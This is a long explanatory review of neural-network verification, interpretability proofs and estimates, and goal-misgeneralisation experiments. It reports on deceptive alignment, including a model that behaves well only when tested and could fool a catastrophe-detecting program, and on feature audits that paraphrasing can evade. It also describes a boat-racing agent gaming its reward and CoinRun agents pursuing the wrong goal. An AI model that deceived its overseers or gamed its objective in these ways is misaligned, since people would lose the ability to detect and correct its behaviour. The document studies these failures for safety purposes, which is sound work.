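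When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the stated condition somewhere in the range, but not necessarily that the aircraft would collide.

Another benchmark tests a network that steers a simplified four-rotor drone. A second network assigns each state of the drone a number, which is lowest at the target state. If this number falls at every step from every state in the region being checked, the drone must approach the target. Engineers call a function with this property a Lyapunov function. Each of the 80 problems covers one range of these numbers. The two best tools reached an answer on all 80 and found that the condition fails somewhere in 12 of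 the ranges. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof covers the imitation, and someone has to judge whether it is close enough to a real drone.

A proof can also establish less when the specification includes a trained network. In one benchmark, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the property to prove is that the car appears at about that distance. Nobody can define this in terms of pixels, so a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the distance.

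### How much the tools solved

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, and completely solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Its results varied greatly between benchmarks, as this selection illustrates:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
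| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The overall 94% figure depends on which problems the organisers included, and almost a third of these come from the tiny sentence classifiers. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the main track, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. That team did try to keep its image benchmarks difficult by removing problems that a simpler version of its method could solve.

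The results also depend on time limits. Each benchmark normally had a total limit of six hours, which allowed 20 seconds for each sentence-classifier problem and an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet-16 problem. Some of the unsolved problems would presumably be solved with more time, but the results do not show how many.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the refinements contribute. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap. Splitting is usually needed to prove that no bad input exists, even though finding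 one is often easy.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported on seven tools and 16 main benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won that year as well and solved 95% of the problems. Its figure for 2026 is slightly lower because the organisers added eight benchmarks to the main track, on which it solved 83%. On the 16 benchmarks from 2025, it improved to about 97%. The largest gain was on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, from 129 of 200 problems to 160, though part of that gain may be luck because the problems were not necessarily identical in the two years.

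### Why size is a poor guide

The table shows that α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGGNet-16, which has 138 million weights, but under two thirds of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the properties being checked differ. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's calculations hardly vary. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change by up to one brightness step out of 255, and their proposers had removed the easy cases. Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities together, and straight-line bounds are looser for products than for ReLUs.

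Two networks that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can switch between active and inactive within the input set, which makes the network harder to verify.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, networks suited to interval arithmetic can in theory approximate any target function, but the construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. In practice, training for these guarantees reduces accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network trained to tolerate changes of two brightness steps per pixel labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the label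 for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate eight steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

A wider version of the two-step network labelled slightly more images correctly (85%), but the certified share fell to 60%. The wider network may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of images for that network, compared with 7% for the narrower one, and some of those images may be safe.

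### Wrong answers

A claim that the property holds is hard to check, and the organisers do not know the right answer to most problems. They therefore accept such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, which is easy to check.

Even with this lenient rule, eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and four others gave none, which is good evidence that those five tools are reliable, but it is the same kind of evidence that testing provides for any program.

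On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. It may have a much better method, or it may have a bug that makes its bounds too tight. It gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's proposers had removed most images with counterexamples, and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

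Some tools do not claim full soundness. SobolBox samples the input set and reports that a property holds if the samples and a further search suggest it. Its developer describes this approach as "high-confidence but unsound". One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who relies on a "verified" network therefore needs to know which method produced the verdict.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In the stricter of two scorings for 2025, NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 properties must have counted as both proved and refuted. The other scoring, which accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth,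 marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong.

For 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated input set. If the network's output for a counterexample fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earned points, but the counterexample could not count against a rival tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise and that borderline cases still depend on the machine.

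One long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check, which would bring network verification closer to proof assistants. At present the whole verifier usually has to be trusted, including its bounding methods, splitting code and graphics-processor arithmetic. Other plans include more rigorous soundness tests, less tuning of tools to individual benchmarks, and a fixed set of problems for measuring progress from year to year.

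### Do any of the properties state a goal?

Most of the properties fall into three groups. Robustness properties require a classifier to give the same label to every input near a given one. A second group requires outputs to stay within a range or in a certain order, as in ACAS Xu. Control properties require a system to remain safe or approach a target from every state in a region. All of these are claims about behaviour on a stated set of inputs, like the delivery robot's speed limit. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe includes a claim about mechanism, for example that a certain part of the network computes distance. Some researchers, however, apply verifiers to interpretability tools.

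Robustness proofs often cover only extremely small sets of inputs. In one benchmark, a classifier must recognise an object as the camera moves forwards or backwards by up to about 0.01 millimetres or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. A robot travelling ten metres down a corridor would need about 500,000 such proofs to cover its path, even if its camera never turned. Those proofs would give little assurance about how the classifier behaves in a new building.

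Control properties come closest to goals because they specify an outcome and cover many ways of reaching it. The drone has to move left from some states and right from others, and a proof shows that it approaches the target from all of them. That is enough for many engineering purposes. But the proof assumes a fixed model of how the drone responds to its motors, so it does not show that the controller would act differently if the motors worked differently. Kenton and colleagues use that test to define an agent. The controller may just follow a fixed rule, like their thermostat.

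Such a proof also cannot distinguish between goals that coincide throughout the region, as reaching the recipient and reaching the yellow mark might for the delivery robot. Version 2.0 of the competition's specification language, which the organisers adopted in 2026, could help because it can express properties that involve several runs of the same network. A developer could specify that, for any two corridor images that differ only in the position of the mark, the robot turns the same way. This would apply the idea behind the experiment with the mouse and the moved cheese to a whole set of cases. A proof would rule out mark-following for those images, and a counterexample would give the developer a pair of images to investigate.

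The developer would still need a precise description of the images. A network that generates them could provide one, as in the benchmark with the pictures of cars, but the proof would cover only the images that this network can produce. It would also not rule out other goals that nobody had thought to test for. None of the benchmarks described for 2026 involves anything like this.

### The distance to language models

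The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights. A language model with 70 billion has about 500 times as many, and the most capable models may be larger still. The gap is much wider for transformers. The benchmark devoted to them stops at 76,000 weights, so the same language model is over 900,000 times as large. Its proposers reduced the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The resulting models label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. (The picture generators reach 68 million weights and some include transformer parts, but they have only five varying inputs.)

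The sentence classifiers show how researchers currently avoid this gap. One of them detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can disclose that it is not. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with a single hidden layer of 128 units then classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. To define the input set, the researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. The verifier checks whether the network classifies every point in that box correctly.

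α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, and 662 of the properties turned out to be false. It is hard to tell how serious this is. Many points in a box may correspond to no possible sentence, so a counterexample need not be something that a user could type. A proof has the opposite weakness, because a rewording that the researchers did not generate could fall outside the box.

Verifying a language model directly would be harder both because the network is larger and because it produces one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next run. A proof about a 1,000-token answer would have to follow every permitted possibility through 1,000 runs, and any looseness in the limits could accumulate from run to run. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by members of the NeuralSAT team, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

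## Proofs and estimates built from an understanding of the network

The verifiers in the competition work from a network's weights, without using any explanation of how the network does its task. By contrast, someone who proves that insertion sort puts every list in order knows why the program works, and bases a proof by induction on that reason instead of splitting the possible lists into smaller and smaller sets. If interpretability researchers could find out why a trained network works, proofs about it might become shorter too.

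*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) began this line of research with transformers small enough for a computer to run on every possible input.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights, and it lacks several components that language models have. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

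An attention head gives every position in the input a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the information at those positions, weighted by their shares. In these networks, the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number at that position, and rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. The shares are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so a 40 gets about 3.4 times the share of a 39 and 41 times that of a 37. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the input 12, 40, 5, 20, the 40 gets nearly the whole share, and the network outputs 40. The last number can also affect the output directly, bypassing the head, but only very slightly.

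The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This hardly affects accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

### How the mechanism shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues wanted theorems of the form "this network is right on at least a fraction *b* of all possible inputs". Each of their proofs consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The calculation produces *b* from the weights of one network. Since the calculation is by far the longer part, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 proof strategies.

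The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

Another strategy relies on the head computing an average. Gross and colleagues proved, in essence, that the network must be right about an input like 5, 40, 12, 20 if it is right about all the simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as 5, 40, 5, 20 and 12, 40, 12, 20. A simpler input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers barely affects the network, so the proof assumes the worst order instead of trying them all. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, not the fourth power, which is why the researchers call this the cubic proof. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, four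 million times fewer than brute force.

An even shorter proof has to avoid examining the largest number, the last number and the third number together. The researchers had learned from the scores that a number well below the largest gets a tiny share whatever its exact value, so the proof puts all such numbers into one group and assumes that the most harmful of them is always present. It also replaces the direct effect of the last number with the worst effect any last number could have. These steps reduce the calculation to about 2²¹ operations, but they also lower the guaranteed accuracy to about 70%.

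Worst cases chosen separately can contradict each other, much as interval arithmetic allows combinations of neuron values that never occur. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem where two quantities depended on the same number. Before taking any minimum, they moved most of the second quantity's dependence on that number into the first. Without this step, the guarantee drops to 35%.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
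|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer numbers to measure, which is the researchers' main evidence that a short proof requires understanding. The cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points, but cutting the work by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points.

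Researchers can also use a proof to test an explanation. The claim that a score depends only on the size of the number is closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others, and proofs that relied on it tended to guarantee more for the networks it fitted better. Researchers could therefore compare two explanations by how much each allows them to prove, which is a more demanding standard than how convincing they sound.

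Average accuracy is a weak guarantee for someone worried about a system's goals. A bound of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the network might do anything. A network that output the smallest number whenever the first number was 17 would be wrong on only about 1.6% of inputs, so the theorem could still be true of it. The task also has no equivalent of the delivery robot's new building, because the network cannot receive any input outside the 16.8 million.

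### Errors that might add up

The explanation of these networks leaves only a small part of them unexplained. Gross and colleagues arranged the attention scores in a table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can keep this pattern and bound everything else.

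The table is the product of several matrices of weights. It would be quicker to simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them together. Each simplification introduces a small error, but the proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst way. When the researchers tried this, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

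If 10,000 errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, they typically add up to about 1 when their signs are unrelated, because most of them cancel, but to 100 when the signs all agree. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out such agreement, and the only way the researchers knew to do that for these networks was the long multiplication they wanted to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. This would be a serious obstacle for language models, which have dozens of layers.

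### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that proof is the wrong standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published with the paper, argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Showing that those interactions are harmless means proving that they contain no harmful pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0, although hardly anyone doubts it.

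People believe this about π because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured. ARC wants to allow the same kind of reasoning about networks. In a *heuristic explanation*, someone lists the structure they have found, assumes there is no other relevant structure, and makes a best estimate on that basis. Finding more structure later changes the estimate, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers afterwards.

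Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find that one unit detects curves and feeds another unit that also responds to curves, they assume that no third unit cancels the effect unless they find one. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, applied the method to the network that finds the largest of four numbers. His draft roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the small errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but they are not guaranteed to be correct.

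ARC also proposed *surprise accounting*, a way to measure how much an explanation explains. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The total surprise of a behaviour is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that had to turn out a certain way for it to work, plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

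ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is like 256 coins all landing heads:

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
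|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR adds 1 bit to the explanation. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which reduces the surprise of each result from 1 bit to about 0.415. In the complete pattern, the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR always outputs "true". This explanation is also a proof, unlike the earlier ones.

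The example also shows how hard an automatic search might be. The pattern in the NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. A search that kept only clear improvements would stop at the OR gate.

ARC suggests judging when to stop looking for patterns by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then copied it in negated form, so there was no further pattern to find. In a trained network, the selection comes from training, so ARC expects that an explanation would have to develop alongside the network, partly to account for any hidden behaviour planted during training.

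### Competing with random samples

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more specific target that ARC had set itself by then. Suppose developers have a program that checks whether an AI model's output is catastrophic, and they want to know how often the model would produce such an output. They could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but if these are rare they might see none.

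Understanding the structure might help. Suppose the program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million samples, whereas they would need about 10¹⁸ to observe a catastrophe directly. But if a single rare phrase in the input triggered all three conditions, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, and the three separate estimates would be the same. Developers whose explanation overlooked the phrase would then underestimate the danger by a factor of a trillion.

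ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every network design, some algorithm can use an explanation of the network's weights to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. Whatever the weights, there must be an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that lets the same algorithm do this. With enough time for 1/*ε*² runs of the network, sampling has an expected squared error of *ε*² times the variance of the output, so the algorithm must achieve that or better.

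The conditions stated so far would allow an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network an extra input, *c*, chosen at random. The algorithm has to estimate the average output for whatever *c* it receives, and an explanation of the permitted length is too short to contain the answer for every possible *c*.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must derive its estimate from the structure of the network and may not treat tested inputs as representative of the rest. Suppose that the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. A pollster would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would still use 0 for the untested inputs until someone supplied a reason for the 1s, so its estimate would be 100 divided by the number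 of possible inputs, which is almost 0. This approach is counterintuitive but right for a system that may behave well only when tested.

An explanation is also useful only if it can be found. A second version of the principle therefore requires a procedure that tracks the training and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the computation. ARC expects people to read only the question and the estimate. The explanation itself might be as large as the network, written in a formal language, and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net".

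This resembles a proof that nobody reads, except that anyone can check a formal proof with a small trusted program, whereas ARC does not require the estimating algorithm to be able to verify the explanation. The assurance would come from a general theorem about the procedure that builds explanations, which would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Anyone relying on an estimate for one particular model would have to trust both that theorem and the way the procedure had been run.

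### Networks with random weights

In 2026 ARC reported success in the simplest case. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks like those in the verification competition) whose weights are random rather than trained. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve.

ARC's algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and, without running the network, calculates the corresponding description for each layer in turn: the average value of each unit, how much it varies, how pairs of units vary together and, if there is time, how larger groups vary together. For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a given accuracy, while the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². At a fixed depth, the algorithm is therefore faster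 than sampling once the layers are wide enough, though it performs less well as layers are added.

ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 330,000 weights. Its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same number of operations, across operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. They often took longer to run, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code for its hardware.

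The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as many operations as it takes to draw *N* samples, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of an event whose probability was 1/(100*N*). *N* samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

These networks are untrained, so they have no learned objective to find. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the second step, a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, to be much harder. The present algorithm works because the values in a random network stay close to a bell curve. Training can create complicated relationships among many units, and the algorithm would need information about which relationships matter. Of the attempts on trained networks that ARC had described by the end of 2025, the most advanced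 was unfinished and covered two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

ARC hopes eventually to catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different aim later. Even a perfect estimator would need a specification of what to look for. In ARC's scheme, a program that recognises catastrophes provides this, but ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the program. The estimate would therefore concern a type of behaviour that people had specified, as in ordinary verification, although it could cover inputs that nobody had tried.

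### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Other researchers use proofs to check explanations of how a network works. Many of these explanations are *circuits*, small sets of a network's parts that are supposed to account for some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix the rest of the network at constant values, run the circuit on sample inputs and compare its output with the full network's.

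Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that circuits that pass this test often fail on almost identical inputs. They worked with small image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. Their method places the circuit next to the full network, feeds both the same image, and uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every image within a small distance of the samples.

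Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling had this property, depending on the set of images. Hadad and colleagues then built circuits by removing one part at a time, and only when the verifier could prove that the remaining parts still agreed with the network, so all of these circuits have the property. They were slightly larger, averaging about 19 image filters instead of 16 for the CIFAR-10 network, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

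The proof doesn't establish that a circuit is the only correct explanation. In a toy example from the same paper, a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, combines six parts by "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of the parts are true. The result always equals *x*₂. One circuit has a single part, which outputs *x*₂. Another has two parts, which compute *x*₁ and "*x*₁ or *x*₂ but not both", and combining them also gives *x*₂. Both circuits match the network on every input. If the delivery robot had two such circuits, one with a part that tracks the desk and one with a part that tracks the yellow mark, a proof that either circuit matched the robot's behaviour would not show which description of the goal was right.

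### A circuit rebuilt so that it can be verified

Language models are much larger, and the claims that people have proved about their circuits are correspondingly narrow. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied circuits that close quotation marks, where the task is to choose a single or double mark to match the opening one. For such a circuit, Somani proves four claims:

- it makes the same choice as a short, readable program on every listed input;
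- changes to the text that should be irrelevant do not affect the choice;
- removing any one of its connections changes the choice for at least one input;
- the choice survives any sufficiently small change to the circuit's final internal values.

Somani first proved all four for a transformer with about 8,000 weights and 128 possible inputs. He then turned to a model about the size of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-weight version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. The final circuit has only three connections, and the proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts.

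Somani altered the model so that the circuit could be verified. He removed a type of component that is awkward to verify, replaced the relevant head's attention pattern with a short program, and readjusted that head's weights. Earlier attempts to find an exact small circuit without replacing the attention pattern came very close but failed on new prompts. In the last attempt, a circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 prompts. A circuit for the almost identical task of closing brackets was right on all 512, but only because it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

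Before installing the program, Somani switched off the two attention heads that his search had identified as important. The model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way of doing the task. This is a problem for anyone trying to inspect a model's goal by finding the part responsible for it, because a second part may produce the same behaviour. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". He makes no claim about how the original model closes quotation marks, and he reports a counterexample that the solver found outside the list.

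A computer could check the first two claims by running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts. The proofs add most for the last claim, because there are infinitely many possible changes to the internal values.

### Certifying where a model attends

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved claims about individual attention heads in an unmodified GPT-2. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The main claim is that a head still attends most to the same token if each number changes by up to *ε*. Related claims bound the total attention on a chosen set of tokens and how widely the attention is spread.

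In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and co-authors gave two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small the same label, "duplicate token head", because both attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested the two heads on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. With *ε* = 0.0005, they could certify the first head on all 60 sentences and the second on only one. Even without any change to the numbers, the first head behaved as labelled on all 60 sentences and the second on only 36, so Zhang and colleagues overstate when they describe the difference as invisible to anyone who looks at single inputs.

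The certified regions are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no region of this size contains a different sentence. At 0.002 they could not certify either head on any of the 60. They also tried a much larger region, the space between five paraphrases of a sentence, on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. For one head, they could certify the main target of attention in about half the cases. For the other, the share ranged from none to about half, depending on the set of paraphrases.

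For the first layer, these certificates are proofs. In later layers, the method relies on an error estimate that the researchers obtained from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 attempts, but this does not guarantee that none exists. Certification also becomes harder as models grow. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, they certified 41% of cases, although an extensive search found no failures in 91%. Each sentence took about 45 minutes.

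### Features that change with the wording

Much research on larger models uses a stand-in for the network's own calculations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that translates the numbers inside a layer into a long list of features, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from them. Only a few features are active at a time. A related network, the *transcoder*, imitates what part of a layer does. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A statement that a model is "thinking about pathogens" usually comes from such a label.

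Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features stay the same when the wording changes. They used stand-ins for GPT-2 and for four models with one to two billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen families. In their opening example, the word "culture" appears in a request about growing a pathogen. When a synonym replaces another word in the request, the most active features relate to workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

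Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. When they replaced a single word, the overlap averaged between 0.37 and 0.79 across a model's layers, depending on the model and the type of stand-in, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. They also report a fall of 95%, with almost all the main features changing, but that figure comes from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. In the worst layers of the other stand-ins, about 4 to 11 features remained.

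Such tests can only show that features change. To prove that some do not, Ladner and Althoff adapted bound propagation and applied it to one layer at a time. For the autoencoder on GPT-2's sixth layer, they could certify only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features as stable. Some of the other 17 or 18 may also be stable in ways that the verifier cannot prove. Some of the instability also comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word paraphrases. If the model's calculation changes, a faithful set of features should change too.

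The certificate has another gap. Verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample paraphrases, recorded the resulting values at each layer, and took the smallest convex region that contains them. The proof covers every point in this region, but a paraphrase that wasn't sampled may fall outside it.

They also certified how closely the stand-ins match the model. The mismatch was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Retraining the sixth-layer autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the certified limit on its mismatch by about 90% and left fewer features active. The number of certifiably stable features rose much less.

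Stability alone would prove little, because a stand-in whose "harmless" features were always active would be perfectly stable but useless. The stand-in's match with the model therefore has to be checked separately. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a stand-in that matches closely may have no feature for some unsafe property. A person reading its list of features could not tell that one was missing. Audits that search features for signs of a hidden aim have the same problem.

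## Training experiments in which the learned goal differs from the specified one

Suppose the delivery robot's developers reward it for every parcel that its scanner records as delivered. The robot could earn the full reward by scanning parcels in the mailroom and leaving them there. This is *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the written objective exactly, but the objective omits something people want. The robot that follows yellow marks is instead a case of goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even if its developers rewarded it only when a parcel reached the right desk.

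*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the standard early case of specification gaming, an agent they trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players normally try to finish the race, but the agent's reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting them repeatedly while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. On average it scored about 20% more than human players.

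Training had made the agent very good at collecting points, as intended. A proof that it met its specification would have been correct but useless, like the proof about the sorting program that returns an empty list. But anyone who watched a race would have seen the problem immediately.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI built for research, a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the coin lies at the end of the level and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many different ones as they like.

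Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the far right. They tested it on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin mainly when it happened to run into it. A later version of the paper adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation".

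The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. They tested all the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted separately how often an agent reached the end without the coin and how often it died or got stuck. Agents trained on a higher percentage of levels with a randomly placed coin ran past the coin less often.

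*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the main experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. A script that randomly chose between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

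Armstrong and his co-authors tested a remedy that his company, Aligned AI, had developed. Their algorithm used unlabelled images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin reward and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The person's choice helped a good deal, but only because the intended goal was among the candidates.

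An agent's score can help to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Koch and colleagues point out that a system that games its specification scores highly on the reward it was trained on, as the boat did. In goal misgeneralisation, the system scores poorly on that reward because it is pursuing something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly even from what they specified.

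### Which goal did the agent learn?

Koch and colleagues first described the agent's goal as reaching the far right end of the level. In a further experiment, they let the agent pass through the wall that normally marks the end. It reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going every time, so its behaviour fits the goal "move right" better than "get to the wall".

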